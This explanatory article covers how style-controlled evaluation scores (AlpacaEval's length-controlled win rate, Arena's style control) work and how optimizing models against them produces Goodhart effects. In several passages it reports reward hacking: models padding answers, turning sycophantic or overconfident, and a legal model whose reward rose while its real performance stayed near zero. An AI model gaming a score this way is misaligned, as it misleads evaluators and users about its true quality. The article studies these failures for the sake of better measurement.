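# Goodhart effects when optimizing against style-controlled evaluation metrics

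## What is a style-controlled score, and how does it become a target?

A style-controlled score measures how good a language model's answers are, with an adjustment meant to remove the effect of length, formatting or tone. Style control means any such adjustment. Evaluators adjust scores because the people and models that grade answers tend to favor length, headings, bold type and lists, often with little regard to content. The raw score is the score before this adjustment, and the adjusted score is the result. An adjusted score becomes a target when a developer trains a model to raise it, or picks a model because it has the highest adjusted score.

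### Judges, win rates and reward models

Many questions people ask chatbots have no single correct answer, so evaluators compare answers with each other. In a pairwise comparison, a judge, either a person or a language model, reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) calls model judges the dominant way to evaluate language models, because human evaluation is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce.

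On AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, a language model compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. The length-controlled (LC) win rate estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses human votes instead. Visitors to the website choose between the answers of two anonymous models, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, added a version of the rating that controls for answer length and for the number of markdown headers, bold elements and lists. Length mattered most. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models from 2024, dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1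 405B rose.

Training needs a number for every answer, and asking a judge each time would cost too much. Developers therefore train a reward model, which learns from a judge's past choices to give any single answer a numerical score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. A language model receives a small extra layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for question $x$ and answer $y$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, then converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

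$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over a large set of recorded choices. This procedure does not separate good reasons for a choice from bad ones, so any property that reliably distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones can raise the score.

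### What judges favor besides quality

Soumik tested five model judges, all released in 2024 or 2025, on pairs of answers with identical content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. Bias was the share of verdicts for the markdown version minus the share for the plain version, so a judge with no preference would score zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. Two human annotators who looked at 30 of the pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time on average, whereas the four judges other than GPT-4o chose it for 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The human sample is small, but the wide gap suggests that these judges don't prefer markdown only because it is easier to read.

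The preference for length is less uniform. When Soumik gave the judges answers expanded to about 2.8 times their original length with no gain in quality, the Llama and Gemini judges favored the longer version (0.24 to 0.44 on the same kind of scale), GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly toward the shorter one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports length-related biases in every reward model tested, though not all in the same direction. Some newer models, whose makers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, favored short wrong answers over correct ones.

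Length and markdown are only the easiest style features to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", to the list, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds vagueness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A benchmark used in *BiasReducer* (2026) has separate tests for assertiveness, sentiment and appeals to authority. Some of the bias toward such features comes from people. In the human preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, the chosen answers are slightly longer and slightly more positive in tone than the rejected ones. These tendencies are weak and would do limited damage in a score that nobody optimizes.

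### Four ways to optimize against a score

The policy is the model that a developer trains or selects, viewed as a probability distribution over possible answers to each question. The term comes from reinforcement learning. The reference policy is the model from which training or selection starts. Optimization pressure is how far training or selection moves the policy from the reference policy toward higher scores.

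**Reinforcement learning.** In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer starts from a model that can follow instructions, trains a reward model on preference data, and then repeats a loop. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, so the quantity that training maximizes is

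$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution has drifted from the second. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, take as a starting point: $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. A smaller $\beta$ means more pressure. At $\beta = 0.1$, if one answer scores 0.2 points above another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. Small errors in the reward can therefore become large differences in behavior.

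Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for the update step. It draws a group of answers to the same question, scores them all, and compares each score with the group's average. Answers that score above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. If a group has eight equally correct answers that differ only in that one has a warmer tone, a reward model that gives warmer answers higher scores will push the policy toward warmth.

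**Direct preference optimization (DPO).** DPO does without a separate reward model, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains, and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. For each pair it minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

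where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The change in an answer's log-probability, times $\beta$, plays the part of the reward. The target here is whatever decided the labels, including a judge's liking for a certain length, which DPO duly passed on to the policy in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026).

**Best-of-N sampling** leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model writes $N$ answers to a question, a reward model or judge scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The optimization pressure is zero at $N = 1$ and grows with $N$. At $N = 1{,}000$, even an unusual kind of answer will reach the user if it scores well enough.

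**Choosing among models.** A developer usually saves many checkpoints, or snapshots of the model during training, and keeps the one that scores best on an evaluation. Research teams compare training recipes the same way, and customers choose products from public leaderboards. This is best-of-N selection applied to models instead of answers. Adjusted scores are already used for such choices. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares ways of labeling preference data partly by AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rate. One recipe did poorly, and the paper names the correction as the likely reason, because that recipe's model wrote answers about 200 characters longer. A team that kept only recipes with a high corrected win rate would be optimizing against the adjusted score even if it never used that score in training.

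### Goodhart's law

The worry about such targets is older than language models. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money supply that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income, but by 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls that the oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 could explain some of this, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures countries had picked as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked, as a humorous aside based on limited observation, that any pattern found in past data is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The version most people now quote, "When a measure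 becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

Goodhart's law is about real regularities. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, illustrates this with wedding rings. Ring sales may well predict the number of births a year or so later, and the correlation is not a coincidence. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. Similarly, longer answers often cover more when they weren't written to please a judge who favors length, but that connection breaks when a model learns to pad its answers.

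Every score contains errors, but these are often tolerable when the score is only used for measurement. Random errors average out over many comparisons, and a bias that affects all models equally doesn't change their ranking. Optimization, however, favors answers that the score overrates. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms. In the mildest, the score equals true quality plus random noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for high noise. If quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, the selected answer is still better than average, but on average half of its score lead over the rest is noise. In a worse case, selection reaches answers for which the earlier relationship between score and quality no longer holds, and a higher score can then accompany lower quality.

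Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model deliberate manipulation. A statistician fits a regression to data that nobody had reason to falsify and publishes the formula. People whom the formula will assess can then alter their inputs, at a cost. When the cost rises with the square of the alteration, a person shifts an input by $b/c$, where $b$ is the input's regression coefficient and $c$ scales the cost. This raises the prediction by $b^2/c$ without changing the true outcome. The regression therefore fails on the new data, even though it described the old data correctly, and people alter the inputs with the largest coefficients most.

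A language model in training needs no such intention, since the update strengthens any trait that raised the score. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an optimizer amplifies the known defects in a score and discovers others. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the outcome over-optimization and notes that it occurs under both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), for example, a legal reasoning model's reward rose steadily in training while a measure of its true performance stayed near zero.

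### Two answers with the same content

Style control is meant to correct for judges' known tendency to reward length and formatting, but it can leave other errors uncorrected. Suppose someone asks why a houseplant's leaves are turning yellow, and the plant has been overwatered.

The plain answer, 30 words long, reads:

The likely cause is overwatering. I'd let the top few centimeters of soil dry out before watering again, and check that the pot drains. The new leaves should come in green.

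The warm answer takes 60 words:

> What a lovely plant to have, and please don't worry, because this is easy to put right! The cause is definitely overwatering. Just let the top few centimeters of soil dry out before you water it again, and make sure that the pot drains properly. Simply do that, and the new leaves will absolutely come in green. You've got this!

Both answers contain the same diagnosis, advice and forecast. The plain answer is arguably a little better because it expresses some doubt, but for this example the two count as equal in substance.

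| Feature | Plain answer | Warm answer | Included in a control for length and markdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 30 | 60 | Yes |
| Headers, bold elements, lists | 0 | 0 | Yes, but there is no difference |
| Words of certainty ("definitely", "absolutely") | 0 | 2 | No |
| Sentences of praise or reassurance | 0 | 2 | No |

Now suppose that a reward model scores the warm answer one point higher, with 0.4 points due to length, 0.3 to confidence and 0.3 to warmth. The raw scores imply that the warm answer wins 73% of the time. A control that removes exactly the length contribution leaves a lead of 0.6 points, or a 65% chance of winning. The correct figure is 50%, because none of the lead comes from quality. Confidence and warmth are unmodeled features, meaning properties that influence the judge but are not variables in the control, and their effect is indistinguishable from quality in the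 adjusted score. A control fitted to real data may remove some of that effect by accident if confident and warm answers also tend to be long. These numbers are invented, but Lambert notes that preference data can give too much weight to being supportive or confident and too little to being accurate, and cites the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model extremely sycophantic.

The leftover 0.6 points may hardly matter for a leaderboard of existing models. If all the models are about equally warm and confident, the error cancels when they are compared, and removing the effect of length is a clear improvement. The error matters more in training, because the adjusted score still rewards extra warmth even though it no longer rewards extra length. Lamparth and colleagues observed a shift of this kind when they penalized length during GRPO training. The answers became shorter, but also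 overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

A style control therefore raises two separate questions. The first is whether the adjustment is right for existing models on the audit distribution, the fixed set of answers that evaluators use to fit or check it. The second is whether it stays right on the policy-induced distribution, the answers a model produces after someone optimizes it against the adjusted score.

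## How are scores adjusted for length and style?

AlpacaEval and Arena both adjust their scores by regression. The evaluator fits a formula that predicts the judge's choices from the identity of the two models and from differences in style between their answers. The evaluator then ranks the models using only the part of the formula that depends on their identity.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

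In AlpacaEval, the model under evaluation and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer a fixed set of 805 instructions. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the model's answer is better, and the raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the benchmark's makers randomized the order of the two answers but did not adjust for length, because human annotators had shown a similar preference for longer answers. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models could gain from the judge's biases in ways that human readers would probably not have rewarded.

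Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a variable on the causal path from the model to the verdict: a different model writes longer or shorter answers, and the length then sways the judge. They want the effect that remains when this path is closed. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, with answers $z_m$ and $z_b$, their regression gives the probability that the model wins as

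$$\sigma\Bigg(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{std}\big(\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)\big)}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Bigg)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model.

The model term is the model's general advantage over the baseline. The length term divides the difference in length between the two answers by the standard deviation of such differences, then applies tanh, which maps the result to between −1 and 1. Because tanh is steep near zero and flat at both ends, the first few hundred extra characters count for more than the next few hundred. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference between these two models. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$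 is the difficulty of the instruction, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ is how much that difficulty affects this model's chances. For example, the baseline might be much stronger at coding than at anything else. Accounting for such differences makes the other estimates more precise.

A joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard first estimates the difficulties $\gamma_x$, with $\psi_m - \psi_b$ held at one. A separate regression for each model then estimates its remaining coefficients from its own 805 comparisons, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores. A mild penalty on large values of $\phi$ limits how much a developer can gain by truncating answers on which a model does badly.

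To get the LC win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average over the instructions:

$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

The adjusted score still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores exactly 50% against itself, and if one model scores 60% against another, the other scores 40%.

In a constructed example with a single instruction, the instruction term is zero, the model term is 0.2, the length coefficient is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the length term is 0.61 and the total is 0.81, which gives a raw win rate of about 69%. Without the length term, the total is 0.2 and the adjusted win rate is about 55%. The raw win rate would be 73% if the answer were two standard deviations longer than the baseline's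 and 40% if it were one standard deviation shorter, but the adjusted rate would still be 55%.

### Style control on Arena

Arena has no fixed baseline. Its ordinary rating gives each model a strength $\beta$ and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. Li and colleagues added style features to this formula in August 2024, so that the probability of a vote for answer A over answer B becomes

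$$\sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k w_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \mathrm{normalize}\!\left(\frac{f_k(A)-f_k(B)}{f_k(A)+f_k(B)}\right)$$

Here $f_k$ is one of four counts: tokens (the word fragments that language models process), markdown headers, bold elements and lists. The regression fits the strengths $\beta$ and the style weights $w$ together to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. The adjusted leaderboard ranks the models by $\beta$ alone. In effect, this ranking predicts which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

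Dividing by the sum makes each difference relative. Before the final normalization, a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. AlpacaEval's formula would treat the two gaps the same. The plain and warm houseplant answers, at 30 and 60 words, also differ by about 0.33 in length and have no difference in formatting.

AlpacaEval's regression estimates a separate length coefficient for each model by comparing instructions on which that model wrote much more than the baseline with instructions on which it didn't. Arena's regression instead estimates a single weight for each feature from the votes on all models. Pooling the votes provides far more data for each estimate, but it requires assuming that extra length helps every model equally.

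The original post, LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, named for the research group that then ran the leaderboard, gives the fitted weights:

| Features in the control | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

With all four features in the formula, an answer that is one unit longer on the normalized scale beats an otherwise equal answer about 56% of the time. The formatting weights are much smaller, but the weight for lists more than triples when the formula omits length, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists and the list count stands in for length. A style weight therefore depends on which other features are in the formula and is not a fixed property of human taste.

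The method can adjust for any feature a program can count or classify. Li and colleagues suggest including words associated with refusals, and *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* from LMArena (now Arena) adds emoji counts and sentiment.

### Effects on the 2024 rankings

On AlpacaEval, the adjustment helped models with short answers and hurt several with long ones. The baseline's answers averaged 2,049 characters. These figures come from the leaderboard of March 19, 2024:

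| Model | Average length | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | up 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | down 8 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |

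The Snorkel model, a small open model trained with DPO and run with best-of-16 sampling, had a higher raw win rate than Claude 3 Opus, but its length-controlled (LC) win rate was ten points lower.

Dubois and colleagues compared the new order with Arena's human ranking to check whether it was better. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree and equals 1 when they are identical, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across the 38 models on both leaderboards. The improvement has a bootstrap p-value of 0.07, just short of conventional statistical significance. The adjusted score also changed much less than the unadjusted score when a prompt told a model to be brief or detailed.

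Arena is an imperfect yardstick because the ranking used in the comparison predates style control and Arena's voters also like long answers, as the weight of 0.249 shows. Dubois and colleagues therefore call it a silver standard. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with several versions of the Arena ranking. Against the February 2024 version, length control raised the correlation from 0.927 to 0.975, close to the original result. Against an August 2024 version with more models, the correlation rose only from 0.944 to 0.953. But when the effect of length was removed from that August ranking, it rose from 0.917 to 0.969. One would expect this pattern if the LC win rate removes a preference that human voters share with the judge.

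On Arena, controlling for all four features dropped GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Llama 3.1 405B stayed 6th overall but rose from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts. Formatting affected Claude 3 Opus's rank more than you would expect from the small markdown weights. Controlling for markdown alone raised it eight places, while controlling for length alone raised it two.

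All these results come from models built before the adjusted scores existed. Their developers may well have optimized against the raw win rate. Dubois and colleagues note that the models that dropped most in rank were open models trained with RLHF, which fits the hypothesis that such models had exploited AlpacaEval's length bias. But nobody had yet trained or selected a model for a high LC win rate. The correlation of 0.98 is therefore evidence that the adjustment worked on the models it was tested on. Agreement with human rankings could be lower for models optimized against the adjusted score, and the 2024 data can't be used to estimate how much lower.

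### Other ways to adjust

**Stratifying by length.** The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one for instructions where the model wrote more than the baseline and one for instructions where it wrote less. If a model writes the longer answer 90% of the time, and wins 60% of those comparisons and 40% of the others, its raw win rate is 58% and its balanced win rate is 50%. The method is easy to explain, but in this example the shorter answers carry half the weight despite covering only about 80 of the 805 instructions, so the estimate is noisy and a developer can exploit it by manipulating a few answers.

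**Dividing by a function of length.** Dubois and colleagues tried several ways of dividing the raw win rate by a function of length. The best one uses a logistic function of the average difference in length. The result is not a true win rate, because two models' scores against each other need not add up to 100%. On the same 38 models, this method had a correlation of 0.96 with Arena, and the length-balanced win rate had 0.95. With so few models, the gaps between these figures and the regression's 0.98 are weak grounds for choosing among the methods. Dubois and colleagues also preferred the regression because its result is easier to interpret.

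**Subtracting a fitted length curve.** The AlpacaEval regression needs to know which model wrote each answer and which instruction it was for. A reward model in training has no use for such labels, since it must score each answer on its own. Huang and colleagues therefore work directly with rewards. They assume that the reward for an answer $y$ to question $x$ is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

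$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

To estimate $b$, they take a large set of scored answers and find the typical reward at each length. The simple version averages the rewards of answers of similar length. The refined version fits a smooth curve by local regression, which gives more weight to nearby lengths and less to outliers. Subtracting the curve from the rewards leaves a score for how good each answer is compared with others of its length. The calculation takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 answers on a single processor.

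The method assumes that longer answers in the data used for the fit are, on average, no better or worse than shorter ones. If longer answers are better, subtracting the curve removes some real quality along with the bias. Huang and colleagues partly address this with a constant that sets how much of the curve to subtract, but someone has to choose its value.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 33 reward models with RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. Accuracy rose by 3.11 points on average. A version that used counts of headers, lists and bold text instead of length added 1.86 points. The average absolute rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. That drop is less impressive than it looks, because they fitted the curve on the same answers they used to measure the correlation. The gain in accuracy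 is better evidence, because the fit didn't use information about which answers were correct.

**A fixed length penalty.** The simplest adjustment subtracts a set amount for each character. Huang and colleagues used 0.001 points per character, a value from earlier work, as a point of comparison. It raised RewardBench accuracy by 2.18 points on average, a large share of what the fitted curve achieved. Its weakness is that reward models use different scales. In a constructed example, a reward model gives an average of 1.0 to answers of 1,000 characters and 1.6 to answers of 1,500 characters. For one question, the long answer scores 1.9 and the short one 1.5:

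| | Long answer | Short answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 1.9 | 1.5 | Long |
| After subtracting the curve | 0.3 | 0.5 | Short |
| After the fixed penalty | 0.4 | 0.5 | Short |
| All rewards ten times larger, curve subtracted | 3 | 5 | Short |
| All rewards ten times larger, same fixed penalty | 17.5 | 14 | Long |

Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which answers the reward model prefers, but it makes the penalty too small to matter. Huang and colleagues saw failures in both directions when they used reward models to rank the models on AlpacaEval. The penalty barely changed the ranking produced with Eurus-RM-7b, but with internlm2-7b-reward it lowered the correlation with the LC ranking from 0.89 to 0.72.

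### Which controls do leaderboards apply by default?

Developers have the most reason to climb the default ranking because it is the one most visitors see. Arena introduced style control in August 2024 as an additional version of its leaderboard. By August 2025, the adjusted version had evidently become the usual default. In its *Leaderboard Changelog* entry for August 26, 2025, Arena announced that the search leaderboard would default to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings because style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat. Arena would not have needed this exception if ordinary ratings had still been the general default.

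The exact date of the switch is less clear. According to the leaderboard's policy page, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the changelog covers all changes of method since July 2025. It has no entry for the switch, so the switch probably happened between August 2024 and July 2025. No entry up to late October 2026 reverses the switch or restores style control as the default for search.

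Arena publishes style-adjusted and unadjusted versions of its text, vision, search and document leaderboards, but only unadjusted ones for code, images and video. According to Arena's *FAQ*, its scores in 2026 still came from a Bradley–Terry regression with extra features for style. LMArena's open-source package *Arena-Rank* includes the extension for style features, so outsiders can fit the same kind of ranking to the votes that Arena releases.

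Arena has since used the same technique to adjust for biases unrelated to style. In March 2026 it began to turn 10% of its one-model chats into battles between two models. In the votes on these battles, the model on the left had an advantage, and so did models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. On May 12, 2026, Arena added a variable for each bias to the regression for the text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

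SEAL Showdown, a similar leaderboard from the data company Scale AI, has controlled for style since its launch in September 2025. Its users chat with a model of their choice and occasionally compare its answer with that of a second, anonymous model. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time, although these raw figures also reflect differences in model quality. The regression resembles Arena's, but it uses plain differences instead of relative ones and controls for token count, markdown element count and loading time. With all three controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat moved from second to first.

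Showdown makes the unusual choice to control for loading time. Its users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load, perhaps because they associated the wait with more careful thought. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. But a model that thinks for longer may also give better answers, so some of that drop may be a penalty for real quality.

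## What does regression adjustment leave in the score?

A regression can remove only the part of a style effect that its formula captures. The rest stays in the model's estimated strength, where it looks like quality. Statisticians call this residual confounding, and it affects a leaderboard even if nobody has optimized a model against the adjusted score. The formula may omit a style feature, measure it with error, or give its effect the wrong shape. A model's answers may also vary too little in style for the regression to separate style from quality.

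### Omitted features

Suppose models A and B answer the same questions, and the log-odds that the judge prefers A's answer (the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the rating formulas) are

$$\beta_A-\beta_B+g\,s+h\,u$$

Here $s$ is the difference between the two answers in a feature that the control includes, such as length, and $u$ is the difference in a feature it omits, such as warmth. The weights $g$ and $h$ measure how strongly $s$ and $u$ influence the judge.

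Every model has its own strength in the regression, so the weight on length comes only from variation around each model's average: does A do better than usual when its answer is longer than usual? If $u$ rises by $\lambda$ for each unit of $s$ in that variation, the regression fits a length weight of $g+h\lambda$ instead of $g$. The estimated gap in strength is then

$$\beta_A-\beta_B+h\,(\bar u-\lambda\,\bar s)$$

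where $\bar s$ and $\bar u$ are the average differences between the two models. The term after the true gap is the omitted-variable bias.

In the houseplant example, length accounted for 0.4 points of the warm answer's lead, and confidence and warmth accounted for the other 0.6. If a model always writes in the warm style, then $g=0.4$, $h=0.6$ and both average differences equal 1. If warmth and length vary independently within each model, $\lambda$ is zero and the full 0.6 remains after adjustment. If warmth rises by half a unit with each unit of length, the length control also removes half of the warmth effect, leaving 0.3.

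The same accident does harm when a model is warm but brief ($\bar s=-1$). Its raw lead is only 0.2, because brevity cancels most of the benefit of warmth, but its adjusted lead is 0.9. The regression corrects for the model's short answers and also for the coldness that usually goes with short answers, although this model's answers are warm. Style control can therefore make an individual comparison worse even if it improves the ranking overall.

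Tone matters to Arena's voters. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji counts and five levels of sentiment to the controls for length and markdown. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in rank, and Claude 3.7, whose tone is more neutral, rose. Arena describes the effect of all the controls together, so some of these shifts may be due to length and markdown. But positive sentiment had a strong effect in a regression without formatting features, and very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

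### Features measured with error

Warmth can't be counted exactly the way tokens can. For the sentiment control, Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a whole conversation and gives the chatbot's replies a single label, from very negative to very positive. Some labels will be wrong, and conversations that correctly get the same label can still differ in sentiment. These errors make the fitted style weight too small, so the regression removes too little of sentiment's effect on the score.

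The size of the shortfall is easy to derive in a linear model. Let the judge's log-odds be $\ell=\Delta\beta+g\,s$, where $\Delta\beta$ is the true gap in strength between two models and $s$ is the true difference in style. The evaluator observes $z=s+e$, where the error $e$ averages zero and is unrelated to everything else. The reliability of the measurement is the share of its variance that comes from true style:

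$$r=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

These are variances within models, because the model strengths absorb the average differences between models. The regression's style weight is

$$\hat g=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z,\ell)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}=\frac{g\,\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}=g\,r$$

If the two models differ in style by $d$ on average, the average log-odds are $\Delta\beta+gd$. The regression subtracts only $grd$, which leaves

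$$\widehat{\Delta\beta}=\Delta\beta+g\,d\,(1-r)$$

If $g=0.5$, $d=1$ and $r=0.7$, and the two models are equal in substance, the more stylish model keeps a lead of $0.5\times1\times0.3=0.15$ log-odds after adjustment. On the Elo scale that leaderboards use, one unit of log-odds is $400/\ln 10\approx174$ points, so the remaining lead is about 26 points, or a predicted win rate of 53.7%. The lead would be 87 points without style control, so the adjustment removes most of the bias, but 26 points can still change a ranking. When Showdown launched, 19 points separated first place from second in Scale AI's table.

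The relevant reliability is the classifier's reliability within models, which can be lower than a validation study suggests. Suppose true warmth varies as much between models as within them. A classifier with a reliability of 0.7 within models would then have a reliability of 0.82 over the pooled answers, because the large differences between models are easier to detect. An evaluator who put the pooled figure into the formula would expect a leftover of 16 points instead of 26. The formula also assumes that the classifier is equally accurate for all models. If it mistakes one model's dry humor for hostility, the regression will also raise that model's score to offset hostility that isn't there.

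Collecting more votes doesn't remove the style effects that regression adjustment leaves in the score. The general result comes from *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016), which examines how often researchers wrongly conclude that one variable matters after controlling for another. In its example, hot weather increases both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, and an analyst controls for the weather using people's ratings of how hot they felt. The ratings have a reliability of 0.40, typical of a single survey question. In a simulated set of 120 observations, adjusting for the ratings reduced the correlation between sales and deaths only from 0.49 to 0.33, while adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. Over 10,000 repetitions, the analyst found a statistically significant but spurious link 92% of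 the time.

Westfall and Yarkoni found that such false positives become more common as the sample grows, because the bias stays the same size while the uncertainty around it shrinks. The leftover 0.15 log-odds has the same effect. Suppose two equally good models are compared directly, and the style weight is already well estimated from the rest of the leaderboard. The chance of finding one of them significantly better in a standard 5% test is about 12% after 100 votes, 66% after 1,000, and practically 100% after 10,000. A narrow confidence interval on a leaderboard is therefore not evidence that the style control worked.

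Their finding that false positives are most common when reliability is moderate, which would mean that a mediocre control can be worse than a very poor one, needs a correction. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced it to the assumption that the variable of interest and the control are equally unreliable. If the variable of interest contains no error, the leftover association falls steadily as the control becomes more reliable. This is the case for leaderboards, since the evaluator knows exactly which model wrote each answer. The proof covers linear models and doesn't directly apply to the logistic regressions behind ratings, but for style effects as small as those in the example, the logistic curve is nearly straight and the linear formula is a good approximation.

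An evaluator who knew $r$ could divide the fitted weight by it and remove the whole effect. Labeling the same answers twice gives an estimate of $r$, but that estimate reflects only the classifier's consistency. A classifier that always wrongly labels formal answers as cold would get a perfect result. Zoh and colleagues describe the same problem in diet surveys, which they compare to a mismarked measuring tape that gives the same wrong reading every time.

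### Effects with the wrong shape

Even with an exact token count, regression adjustment leaves some length bias in the score if its formula misdescribes how length affects the judge. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small neural network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. Reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that, the curve was much flatter and in some cases sloped slightly downward.

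In a constructed example, each token up to 100 adds 0.01 to the log-odds and further tokens add nothing. An answer of 100 tokens then gains 0.5 over one of 50, while an answer of 1,000 tokens gains nothing over one of 500. Arena's formula uses relative differences, so it applies the same correction to both pairs. If the fitted weight is a compromise that removes 0.25 from each, the longer answer keeps an undeserved 0.25 in the short pair and loses 0.25 in the long pair. AlpacaEval's formula uses absolute differences, so it removes more from the long pair, which needs no correction. Neither formula could represent a curve like the one Zhao and colleagues found, though that curve comes from reward models trained on one set of dialogues, and human voters may respond differently.

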